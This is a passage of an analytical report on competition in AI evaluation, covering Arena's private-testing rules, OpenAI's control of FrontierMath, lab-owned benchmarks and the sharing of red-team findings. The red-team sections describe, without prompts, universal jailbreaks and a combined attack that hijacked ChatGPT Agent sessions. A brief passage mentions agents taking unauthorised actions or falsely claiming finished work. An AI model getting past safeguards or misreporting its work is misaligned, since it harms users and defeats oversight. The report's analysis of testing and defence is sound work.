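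A more important dispute is over how much private testing raises a score. Arena rejected the claim that it adds 100 points or more, because the figure came from a simulation in which the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves. This criticism is correct. The simulations show that a lab with weaker models can overtake a stronger competitor by entering more of them, but not how often this happens or by how much.

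Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Messing later projected a gain of 10 points for 27 versions at a similar number of votes, which supports Arena's estimate. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, that estimate implies a gain of about 19 points if each version gets only 1,000 votes, the minimum under Arena's current policy.

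The two sides also interpreted the test with identical models differently. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. That is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a lab that can choose the higher score benefits from noise. Arena also complained that the paper had left out the intervals, which the current version includes.

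Arena said that any provider could submit as many versions as it liked, capacity permitting, and that large labs submit more because they develop more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting vision models, which was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that this permission is of little use to a lab that does not know about it. They say they learned that labs were testing multiple versions only in November 2024, after asking Arena why one of their models appeared so rarely. At least four of the nine Cohere models were part of their investigation, so the Cohere figure does not settle whether large labs received preferential treatment.

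Arena also denied having an "unstated policy", and each side is partly right. Arena had published its rules on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, so anonymous testing was publicly known. However, it promised in its reply that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version had not made this clear.

Arena objected that the training experiment's 112% relative gain in win rate was measured on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts with an automatic judge, and so is not evidence about Arena itself. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a high correlation across existing models does not guarantee that training for one test will raise scores equally on the other. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts,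 but the size of the gain with human voters is unknown.

Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. The researchers say this conflicts with a commitment to consistent sampling that Arena published in December 2024. The extra battles make a model's rating more precise and do not in themselves inflate it. However, they also give the model's developer more data.

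### Luck, choice and learning

Private testing can raise a lab's rating through luck, by helping the lab choose a better version, or by giving it data to learn from. Arena's reply deals mainly with luck, which is the easiest of the three to correct.

New votes dilute a lucky start. If Arena pools all votes equally, the remaining gain is

remaining gain = initial gain × private votes / (private votes + new votes)

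If a model starts with a lucky gain of 11 points from 3,000 private votes, about 7 points would remain after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. Popular models collect new votes quickly, so the gain should fade soon, but a launch attracts the most attention in its first days, when the gain is largest.

The gain from choosing a better version lasts, and Arena sees it as a benefit to everyone, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". This is a reasonable defence of private testing but a less persuasive one of unequal testing, because a lab that tests only one version has fewer chances to find a good one.

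Learning from the data is harder to judge. Arena shares conversations from private tests with the labs so that they can improve their models, and users benefit if the answers become more helpful. But a lab may learn only what wins votes. Meta customised a version of Llama 4 for voters' preferences and released a different one, so people who downloaded Llama 4 did not get the model that had earned the rating.

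*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions a lab could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. The number depends on how correlated the versions' errors are, because near-copies give a lab few extra chances at a lucky score. In the paper's illustrative scenarios, 27 correlated versions require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

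That discount is probably smaller on Arena. Yang and Chen studied fixed benchmarks, where all versions answer the same questions and so tend to make the same mistakes. On Arena, each version gets different prompts from different users, so the errors should be closer to independent.

They also audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models on fixed benchmarks. Of 394 leads that one provider's model had over the next, only three passed an ordinary significance test, and one remained significant after a standard correction for 27 hidden versions. Most of these small differences in rank therefore meant little even if nobody had tested privately. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) attributes this to sorting models by score, which favours those with lucky errors even if each model takes the test only once. Private testing adds to this problem and lets some labs benefit from it more than others.

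### Arena's rules since 2025

Arena has adopted several of the changes its critics asked for. It keeps a public list of retired models and, since July 2025, has recorded changes to its methods in a *Leaderboard Changelog*. It also shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst positions that the confidence intervals allow, so readers can now see when neighbouring models are statistically tied.

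Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated on 30 April, allows all providers to privately test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". It sets no maximum and does not require Arena or the lab to disclose how many variants the lab tested. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit and for publication of all scores.

A model that has been through private testing now carries a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to use such a label only when a lab tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers any model tested anonymously, but no longer specifies how many new votes are needed. The label indicates that a score may partly reflect luck, but does not correct the score for it.

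Another rule addresses what happened with Llama 4. A lab may put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its general release if it confirms in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the two differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released version.

Labs still have more control over private tests than over public ones. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it finishes the test without pausing and publishes the score, but a lab can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Unreleased models can also take up much of the site's traffic, since the rules guarantee only that 20% of battles will be between public models and that the rest will include at least one public model.

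### Selling evaluations to labs

Arena's relationship with the labs has also become commercial. When it announced that it would become a company, Arena said it had not "fully worked out the business model" but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation. It raised $100 million in seed funding and later launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which offers customers detailed results based on users' votes, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times.

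Arena's business has grown quickly. It raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). Its annualised revenue was then $30 million. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that it had reached $100 million by June. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) names Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors.

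The investment-research firm Sacra says Arena's customers pay based on how many battles, votes and prompts they use. Arena therefore earns more when labs test more versions, which gives it a financial reason not to strictly limit the number. Its income also depends on companies whose models it ranks.

To address this conflict of interest, Arena promises to evaluate all models by the same method, whether or not they are public, and to give no customer preferential treatment. It also promises flexible pricing for open-weight developers and non-profits. No published evidence shows that paying customers get higher ratings. The more likely advantage is more and faster feedback, because a lab with a larger budget can buy more votes and get a delivery date for the results.

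Arena now sells or publishes evaluations other than human votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, in July 2026 it launched AutoEvals, which ranks models with automatic judges built from millions of users' preferences. In October it added an Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely or claim to have finished work that they have not. Automatic judges do not have to wait for users to vote, so capacity may limit testing less. Capacity still limits testing that relies on human votes, and Arena's policy gives no rule for dividing it when several labs want it at once.

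## Tests and testing tools owned or paid for by one lab

Arena's rules apply, at least formally, to every lab that supplies a model, but other tests belong to a single lab that paid for them, wrote them or bought the company that runs them. The owner may see the questions before its competitors do, decide who else sees them, or close a service that others relied on. The best-documented case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

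### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems for it, each with an answer that a program can check. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The leading models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The problems were unpublished, and many people, including some of the mathematicians, assumed only Epoch AI could see them.

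Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but a held-out set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. Google and Anthropic could therefore find out how their models scored on FrontierMath, but could not study the problems without OpenAI's permission.

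Under the contract, Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. Epoch AI revised its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The revised paper did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

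That came out in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong complained that contributors had been working for OpenAI without knowing it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the organisation should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Although some contributors had heard that an AI company was paying, many had not, and Epoch AI later added that the contract had never stopped it from telling them.

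Critics also objected to how OpenAI presented the result. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose "the extent to which they were given a competitive advantage" and whether it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly.

### What OpenAI could do with the problems

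Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Outsiders cannot check either statement. OpenAI presented o3 only six weeks after Epoch AI announced the benchmark, which makes McAleese's statement more plausible but has no bearing on later models.

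A lab that promises not to train on a test can still use it for more than choosing between checkpoints. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* describes one such use. Some reasoning systems rely on a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of an argument. A lab could use FrontierMath's solutions to check whether that model recognises good steps, without adding any problems to the training data. The post does not allege that OpenAI did this, but it asks for written agreements that say whether a lab may use a test for training, for validation or only for a final evaluation.

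Fresh problems can be useful during training. In 2026, a group of mathematicians called First Proof published a batch of research problems and waited a week before releasing the solutions. In OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, the researcher James R. Lee describes trying them on a model that was still in training. It solved two at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on. Lee called the problems "the perfect testbed". Any lab could have done the same with First Proof's problems, because they were public, but only OpenAI could do it with FrontierMath.

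One reader of the LessWrong post thought the advantage was small, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write it a private validation set. Epoch AI's prices support this. It paid contributors roughly $300 to $1,000 per problem, so the fees for 300 problems would come to at most about $300,000, before the cost of staff and checking. Every leading lab could afford that. But a competitor that commissioned its own problems would still not know what was on FrontierMath, the test journalists and investors were using to compare it with OpenAI.

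The held-out set was supposed to settle such doubts, but it did not exist when OpenAI announced o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said in January that he believed the score was genuine but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had finished the set and run its own test. Epoch AI then published a plan to give OpenAI the statements of the 50 held-out problems but not their solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Romer dismissed this as an illusion, arguing that OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems.

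Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI published its own result, only about 10%, on 18 April 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons why this was lower than OpenAI's score. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or let the model compute for longer. It had also tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Finally, the o3 that OpenAI released ran with less computing power than the version it had shown in December. None of these explanations involves leaked answers, and a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored higher than 10%.

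### Scores on seen and held-out problems

If OpenAI's models benefited from its access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others. Epoch AI has published figures for three models. FrontierMath has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of exceptionally hard problems, Tier 4.

| Model | Part of FrontierMath | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
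|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 11% of 28 | 25% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The GPT-5 Pro figures are based on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports that five of the eight problems the model solved were held out. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds "no evidence of over-fitting" in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that neither difference is statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

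These samples are too small to rule out a real advantage. The standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, on n₁ and n₂ problems, is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

For GPT-5.4 Pro on Tiers 1–3, this is 7.5 percentage points. The observed gap of about 10 points could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +25 points, so the data are compatible with either no benefit or a large one.

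On Tier 4, all three models did better on the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen, probably because those problems are easier. That difference in difficulty could hide a moderate advantage on the other 28, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. A better check would split the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models in the same way. If their gaps were as large as those of OpenAI's models, OpenAI's access probably made no difference. Epoch AI's posts on these three models do not give that breakdown.

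"Held out" also means something different in the two rows for GPT-5.4 Pro. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems and the solutions to all but 53, so Romer's objection still applies. On Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems, which makes this a cleaner but very small test.

Even these problems reach OpenAI's servers whenever Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model. For GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI entered them by hand on the ChatGPT website. For data security, it ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, through Fireworks, an independent hosting company. That is seldom possible with a closed model. The secrecy of the held-out set therefore depends partly on labs choosing not to look for the problems in their logs, though nobody has shown that a lab has collected FrontierMath problems this way.

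Developers without any access to the problems have also done well. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a system of AI agents with the same name. According to the paper, Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The comparison was uneven because the system had no limit on computation, while Epoch AI's usual tests impose one.

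### The June 2026 corrections

On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. The benchmark now has 338 problems, 12 of them public. Exclusive access had probably made the errors harder to find, because for a year and a half hardly anyone could read the solutions except Epoch AI, OpenAI and the mathematicians who wrote or reviewed them.

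The corrections provide some indirect evidence about memorisation. A model that had learned wrong official answers would have gained points on the old version and lost them on the new one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose and that the ranking of models stayed similar. OpenAI's models therefore do not seem to have relied heavily on the old answers, although smaller effects could have left the ranking broadly unchanged.

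Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place on the new version of FrontierMath, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI lost the lead despite any advantage it had gained from owning the test.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, but that access is now much less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4. If that score refers to the 41 private problems, the model missed one. When the best models solve nearly every problem, labs can no longer use the test to distinguish between them or to tell which of their own checkpoints is better.

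### Tests that labs build themselves

Labs also write their own benchmarks and publish part of them. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, including drafting a legal brief and a nursing care plan. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks in the full set.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came out ahead of the models from OpenAI, which owns the test. OpenAI's later *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the new model led, winning or tying 84.9% of comparisons, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 may well be better at this kind of work, but OpenAI can also run all 1,320 tasks as often as it likes while developing a model, whereas its competitors can practise on 220.

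The same announcement reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a programming test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for its predecessor. It gives no scores for other companies' models, so readers can see that OpenAI improved on its own test but can't use the results to compare it with competitors.

FrontierScience, another OpenAI benchmark, tests physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI started with more than 700 questions, published 160 and is holding back the rest to check for contamination, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. This precaution is sensible, because a model that does much better on the published questions than on the unpublished ones was probably trained on the published ones. But only OpenAI can run that check, and its own GPT-5.2 ranked first when the benchmark came out.

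These tests damage trust less than FrontierMath did, because their names and announcements make clear who owns them, so sceptical readers can discount the scores. FrontierMath had the credibility of an independent research group, and for its first six weeks readers had no reason to discount its scores.

### The ARC Prize's semi-private tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, takes a different approach. Its ARC-AGI tests are puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, has three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public set. The foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs. It keeps the private set for a prize contest in which entrants' programs run without an internet connection.

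The foundation calls its test set "semi-private" because the companies' servers receive the tasks during a test. In practice, the term also fits Epoch AI's held-out problems. No lab owns the foundation's tasks, though, and each lab that submits a model gets the same limited exposure to them.

This arrangement equalises access to the questions but not to everything else that affects a score. ARC-AGI-3, the latest edition, places models in interactive environments. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model got 62.7% with the standard harness, the testing software that treats all providers alike. OpenAI's announcement gives 99.9%, apparently with the custom adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* stresses that OpenAI did not administer the benchmark. This guards against leaked tasks, but any gap between OpenAI's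 99.9% and another lab's score on the standard harness would mostly reflect the difference in software.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

A lab can also own part of a company that tests its competitors. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale's main business was preparing training data for AI labs, including several of Meta's competitors. It also ran leaderboards with private questions and had helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark of expert knowledge.

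Within days of the deal, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to end most of its work with the company. OpenAI confirmed that it was also winding down its work with Scale, but had started before the deal. Scale said it would remain independent and would not give Meta its customers' data. The labs had reason to worry, because the tasks a lab sends to a data contractor reveal what it is trying to improve. Similarly, a lab that commissions a private test of its model's legal reasoning tells the tester where it suspects a weakness.

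Scale kept its place in government testing after Meta invested in it. Four months before the investment, in February 2025, it had signed a research agreement with CAISI, the US testing unit now called CAISSI. The first benchmark from that partnership, DualChem, appeared in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 leading models. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

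Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the DualChem questions were new to the models and that Scale held the data out because models overfit to widely distributed tests. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves open who at Scale can read the questions and whether Meta, Scale's largest shareholder, could ever obtain them. No public evidence suggests that Meta has. Under an arrangement like FrontierMath's, outsiders would at least know which problems the owner had seen. For DualChem, it would help if Scale plainly described the barrier between its evaluation staff and Meta.

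Google could move its data contracts to another company, but competing labs cannot choose which company writes the government's chemistry test.

### Evaluation companies that labs have bought

Labs have also absorbed several small companies whose software other businesses used to test or monitor models. They bought some outright and hired only the teams from others.

| Company | What it offered | Buyer or employer | Outside customers |
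|---|---|---|---|
| Context.ai | Evaluation and analytics for products built on language models | OpenAI hired the team, April 2025 | The company wound down its products |
| Humanloop | Tools for managing prompts and evaluating models | Anthropic hired the founders and much of the team, August 2025 | The platform closed in September 2025 |
| Neptune | Software for monitoring models during training | OpenAI announced a purchase, December 2025 | The company ended its outside service in early 2026 |
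| Promptfoo | Open-source tools for evaluation and red-teaming | OpenAI announced a purchase, March 2026 | OpenAI promised to keep the open-source version and serve existing customers |

In three of the four cases, outside customers lost the service, usually with a few months or less to move their records. The harm was probably modest, because other companies sell similar tools and some of the best software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, is free. The companies in these cases were also young, and some might have closed anyway. Customers mainly lost time and continuity, since results from a new tool may not be comparable with old ones when graders and default settings differ.

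Promptfoo raises a different problem because it is still available. Its users test models from many providers, and OpenAI now employs the people who decide which attacks the software includes and how it grades the answers. Open code limits what an owner can do with this control, because users can inspect the tests and, if they dislike a change, keep an older copy or develop their own version. They have less protection in a hosted service, where the owner may also be able to see what customers test and which models fail.

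### Paying for a test without controlling it

The best defence of lab ownership is that hard tests are expensive and few others will pay for them. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. An earlier pilot had depended on a private investor, Nat Friedman. Competitors also got a demanding test of their own models without paying for the problems.

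Marking the answers can take as much work as writing the questions. First Proof paid experts to judge full proofs for its second batch, and they met at Harvard for two days of intensive review, according to Scientific American. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI-written solutions "a painful, thankless task". Only four systems took part, one from OpenAI and three from academic groups.

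Somebody has to pay for testing, but a sponsor does not need exclusive access in return. xAI paid Epoch AI and supplied computing credits to have its Grok 4 model tested on FrontierMath. Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, partly because of network errors.

Epoch AI's later benchmarks separate funding from control more thoroughly. Its *FrontierMath* page on Open Problems describes a set that began in January 2026 with 14 unsolved research problems and a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. The problems are public and have no answer key to leak. Labs can pay for the verifiers, the programs that check a proposed solution, and Epoch AI commits to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". A buyer must tell Epoch AI and the problem's contributor if it solves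 the problem.

The fee could still keep out a small lab. Labs can also use a verifier as an automatic grader for reinforcement learning, so those that can pay will get more practice. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists among its September 2026 releases, may give richer labs less of an advantage. It consists of 68 significant problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. Epoch AI's partners wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and each system must work within a fixed budget.

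These alternatives came after FrontierMath had made Epoch AI well known, and a grant of this kind may not have been available in 2024. OpenAI's money probably got a valuable test built sooner. The secrecy, which the test did not need, is harder to defend, as is the ban on showing rivals the problems that OpenAI could study. Sharing the problems with rivals after a delay, or giving equal access to any lab willing to contribute to the cost, would have preserved most of the incentive to pay.

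The published scores do not show that OpenAI's models gained from the arrangement. The harm to Epoch AI is more certain, because it could not vouch for the most widely reported result on its own benchmark when OpenAI announced it.

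## Outside testers and access to red-team findings

Labs can buy benchmarks and testing companies, but they also need outsiders to attack their models and explain how the safeguards failed. These testers normally give the details only to the lab whose model they attacked. A competitor's model may have the same weakness, and the competitor may not find out until someone exploits it.

### What outsiders add to a lab's own tests

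Outside testers can find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, before an attacker does, so the lab can fix the weakness in private. Testers also bring expertise that a lab may be unable to hire. Few people can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and much of what they know is classified.

In 2025 Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to build a classifier, a program that flags dangerous conversations. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the classifier already runs on Claude's traffic, and early data suggests that it works well on real conversations. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* credits the government with the specialist knowledge and the company with the technical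 skills. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. This would save competitors some design work, but they would still need time from the same government experts.

Customers also give more weight to a good result from an outside tester than to a lab's own assurances. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The company launched the index in December 2026, partly to help decision-makers choose between models.

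### One flaw, from discovery to repair

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes in unusual detail how testers found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Early access helped staff at CAISI, the US government's testing unit, understand how the system worked. They then tested the released version and found two new flaws.

After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself to get around other protections that had at first seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI published its account in September 2025, about two months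 after the product's release.

Competitors were at a disadvantage from the start because CAISI's specialists could not study another lab's agent while they were working on OpenAI's. CAISI then sent its report to OpenAI, whose account mentions no other recipient. Some details were probably specific to OpenAI's software, but any company that sells agents has to worry about attacks that combine ordinary software flaws with manipulation of the model. Other companies could read about the general problem only after OpenAI had fixed its own product. They might benefit more if CAISI later tested their agents, since its staff now had experience with this kind of attack, but they would need their own agreements with CAISI.

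### What labs let government testers see

UK AISI, the British testing institute, worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute's testers prototypes of the safeguards, models with some restrictions removed, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that they could keep working.

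Teams from OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement of the rules and the training of its classifiers. By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its experts could still find universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, but only with sophisticated techniques. These set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

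Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the classifiers that protect Claude. Government testers examined several early versions of the classifiers, including some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with varying levels of protection, documents about known weaknesses and the classifiers' live scores. Many of the findings led to patches or better detection. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards against a class of attacks.

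NIST, CAISI's parent agency, confirms that the work produced concrete security improvements. But all these accounts come from organisations that took part, and none includes attack success rates from before and after the repairs, so the size of the improvements is unknown.

This kind of testing also takes a lot of work from the lab. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers during critical phases. A small developer might struggle to spare the engineers even if government experts helped for free.

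### Labs testing each other

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the models as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. Both companies temporarily relaxed some safeguards for the tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that reasoning models from both labs resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

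Each lab could check its models against tests it had not designed and learned something about a competitor's weaknesses. Other labs could read the published conclusions, but the two participants presumably learned more from running the tests than they wrote down. The exercise did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month, so the results revealed less about OpenAI's newest safeguards.

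Labs generally need permission to test a competitor's model this thoroughly. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that trying to elicit harmful answers violates developers' usage policies. Labs are more tolerant of ordinary benchmarking. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. A lab can therefore usually benchmark a competitor's public model, but the competitor decides who may test it with safeguards removed.

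### Findings that stay with one lab

Labs also compete for help from independent researchers who find jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid researchers to disclose even repaired weaknesses without the company's express consent.

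The NDAs do not make clear whether a researcher may warn a second lab that the same jailbreak works on its model. A bounty can therefore give one lab exclusive use of a finding that its competitors also need. Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing a jailbreak could help attackers before labs fix the weakness, but that does not justify withholding the finding from another affected lab or keeping it secret indefinitely.

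Anthropic has more open terms for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA and report it to other affected companies. Researchers can also publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme pays nothing and covers only that model. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have.

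### The Frontier Model Forum as a club

The details of a jailbreak are what economists call a club good, something that members can share without using it up but can withhold from everyone else. Six labs can use the same report to improve their safeguards, and a contract can prevent them from passing it to a seventh.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they all signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking. SpaceXAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members.

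Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists permitted uses such as building better safeguards and evaluations, and training models to correct known safety gaps. This restriction limits the commercial value of membership, although stronger safeguards may still help a lab sell its model or release it on time.

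According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have used their information-sharing agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and to develop test datasets for biological and hacking risks. The Forum reports that this led to concrete improvements but does not say how many findings were shared or which members supplied them. Since sharing is voluntary, a member can keep its most valuable findings to itself. The Forum acknowledges that fear of competitive disadvantage can quickly undermine such sharing.

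A simple calculation gives an idea of what membership could be worth. Suppose some weaknesses affect every lab's models, and each lab has an independent probability p of finding any one of them. If n labs share everything they find, then

share of weaknesses known to each member = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 20%, a lab working alone knows about 20% of the weaknesses, while each of six members knows about 74%. Admitting a seventh lab raises each member's share to 79%, a gain of 5 percentage points for the existing members and 59 for the new one. The true difference between these gains is probably smaller, because many weaknesses are specific to one model and labs tend to find the same obvious ones. But the existing members would still have little commercial reason to admit a competitor that gains so much more than they do.

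The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for joining: the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The safety requirement makes it easier to trust members with working jailbreaks, but it can also exclude the labs that most need help. The board consists of one executive from each of the six members.

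The group had not grown by mid-2026. In February the Forum announced plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working on this. In June the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee that all six members were party to the agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share.

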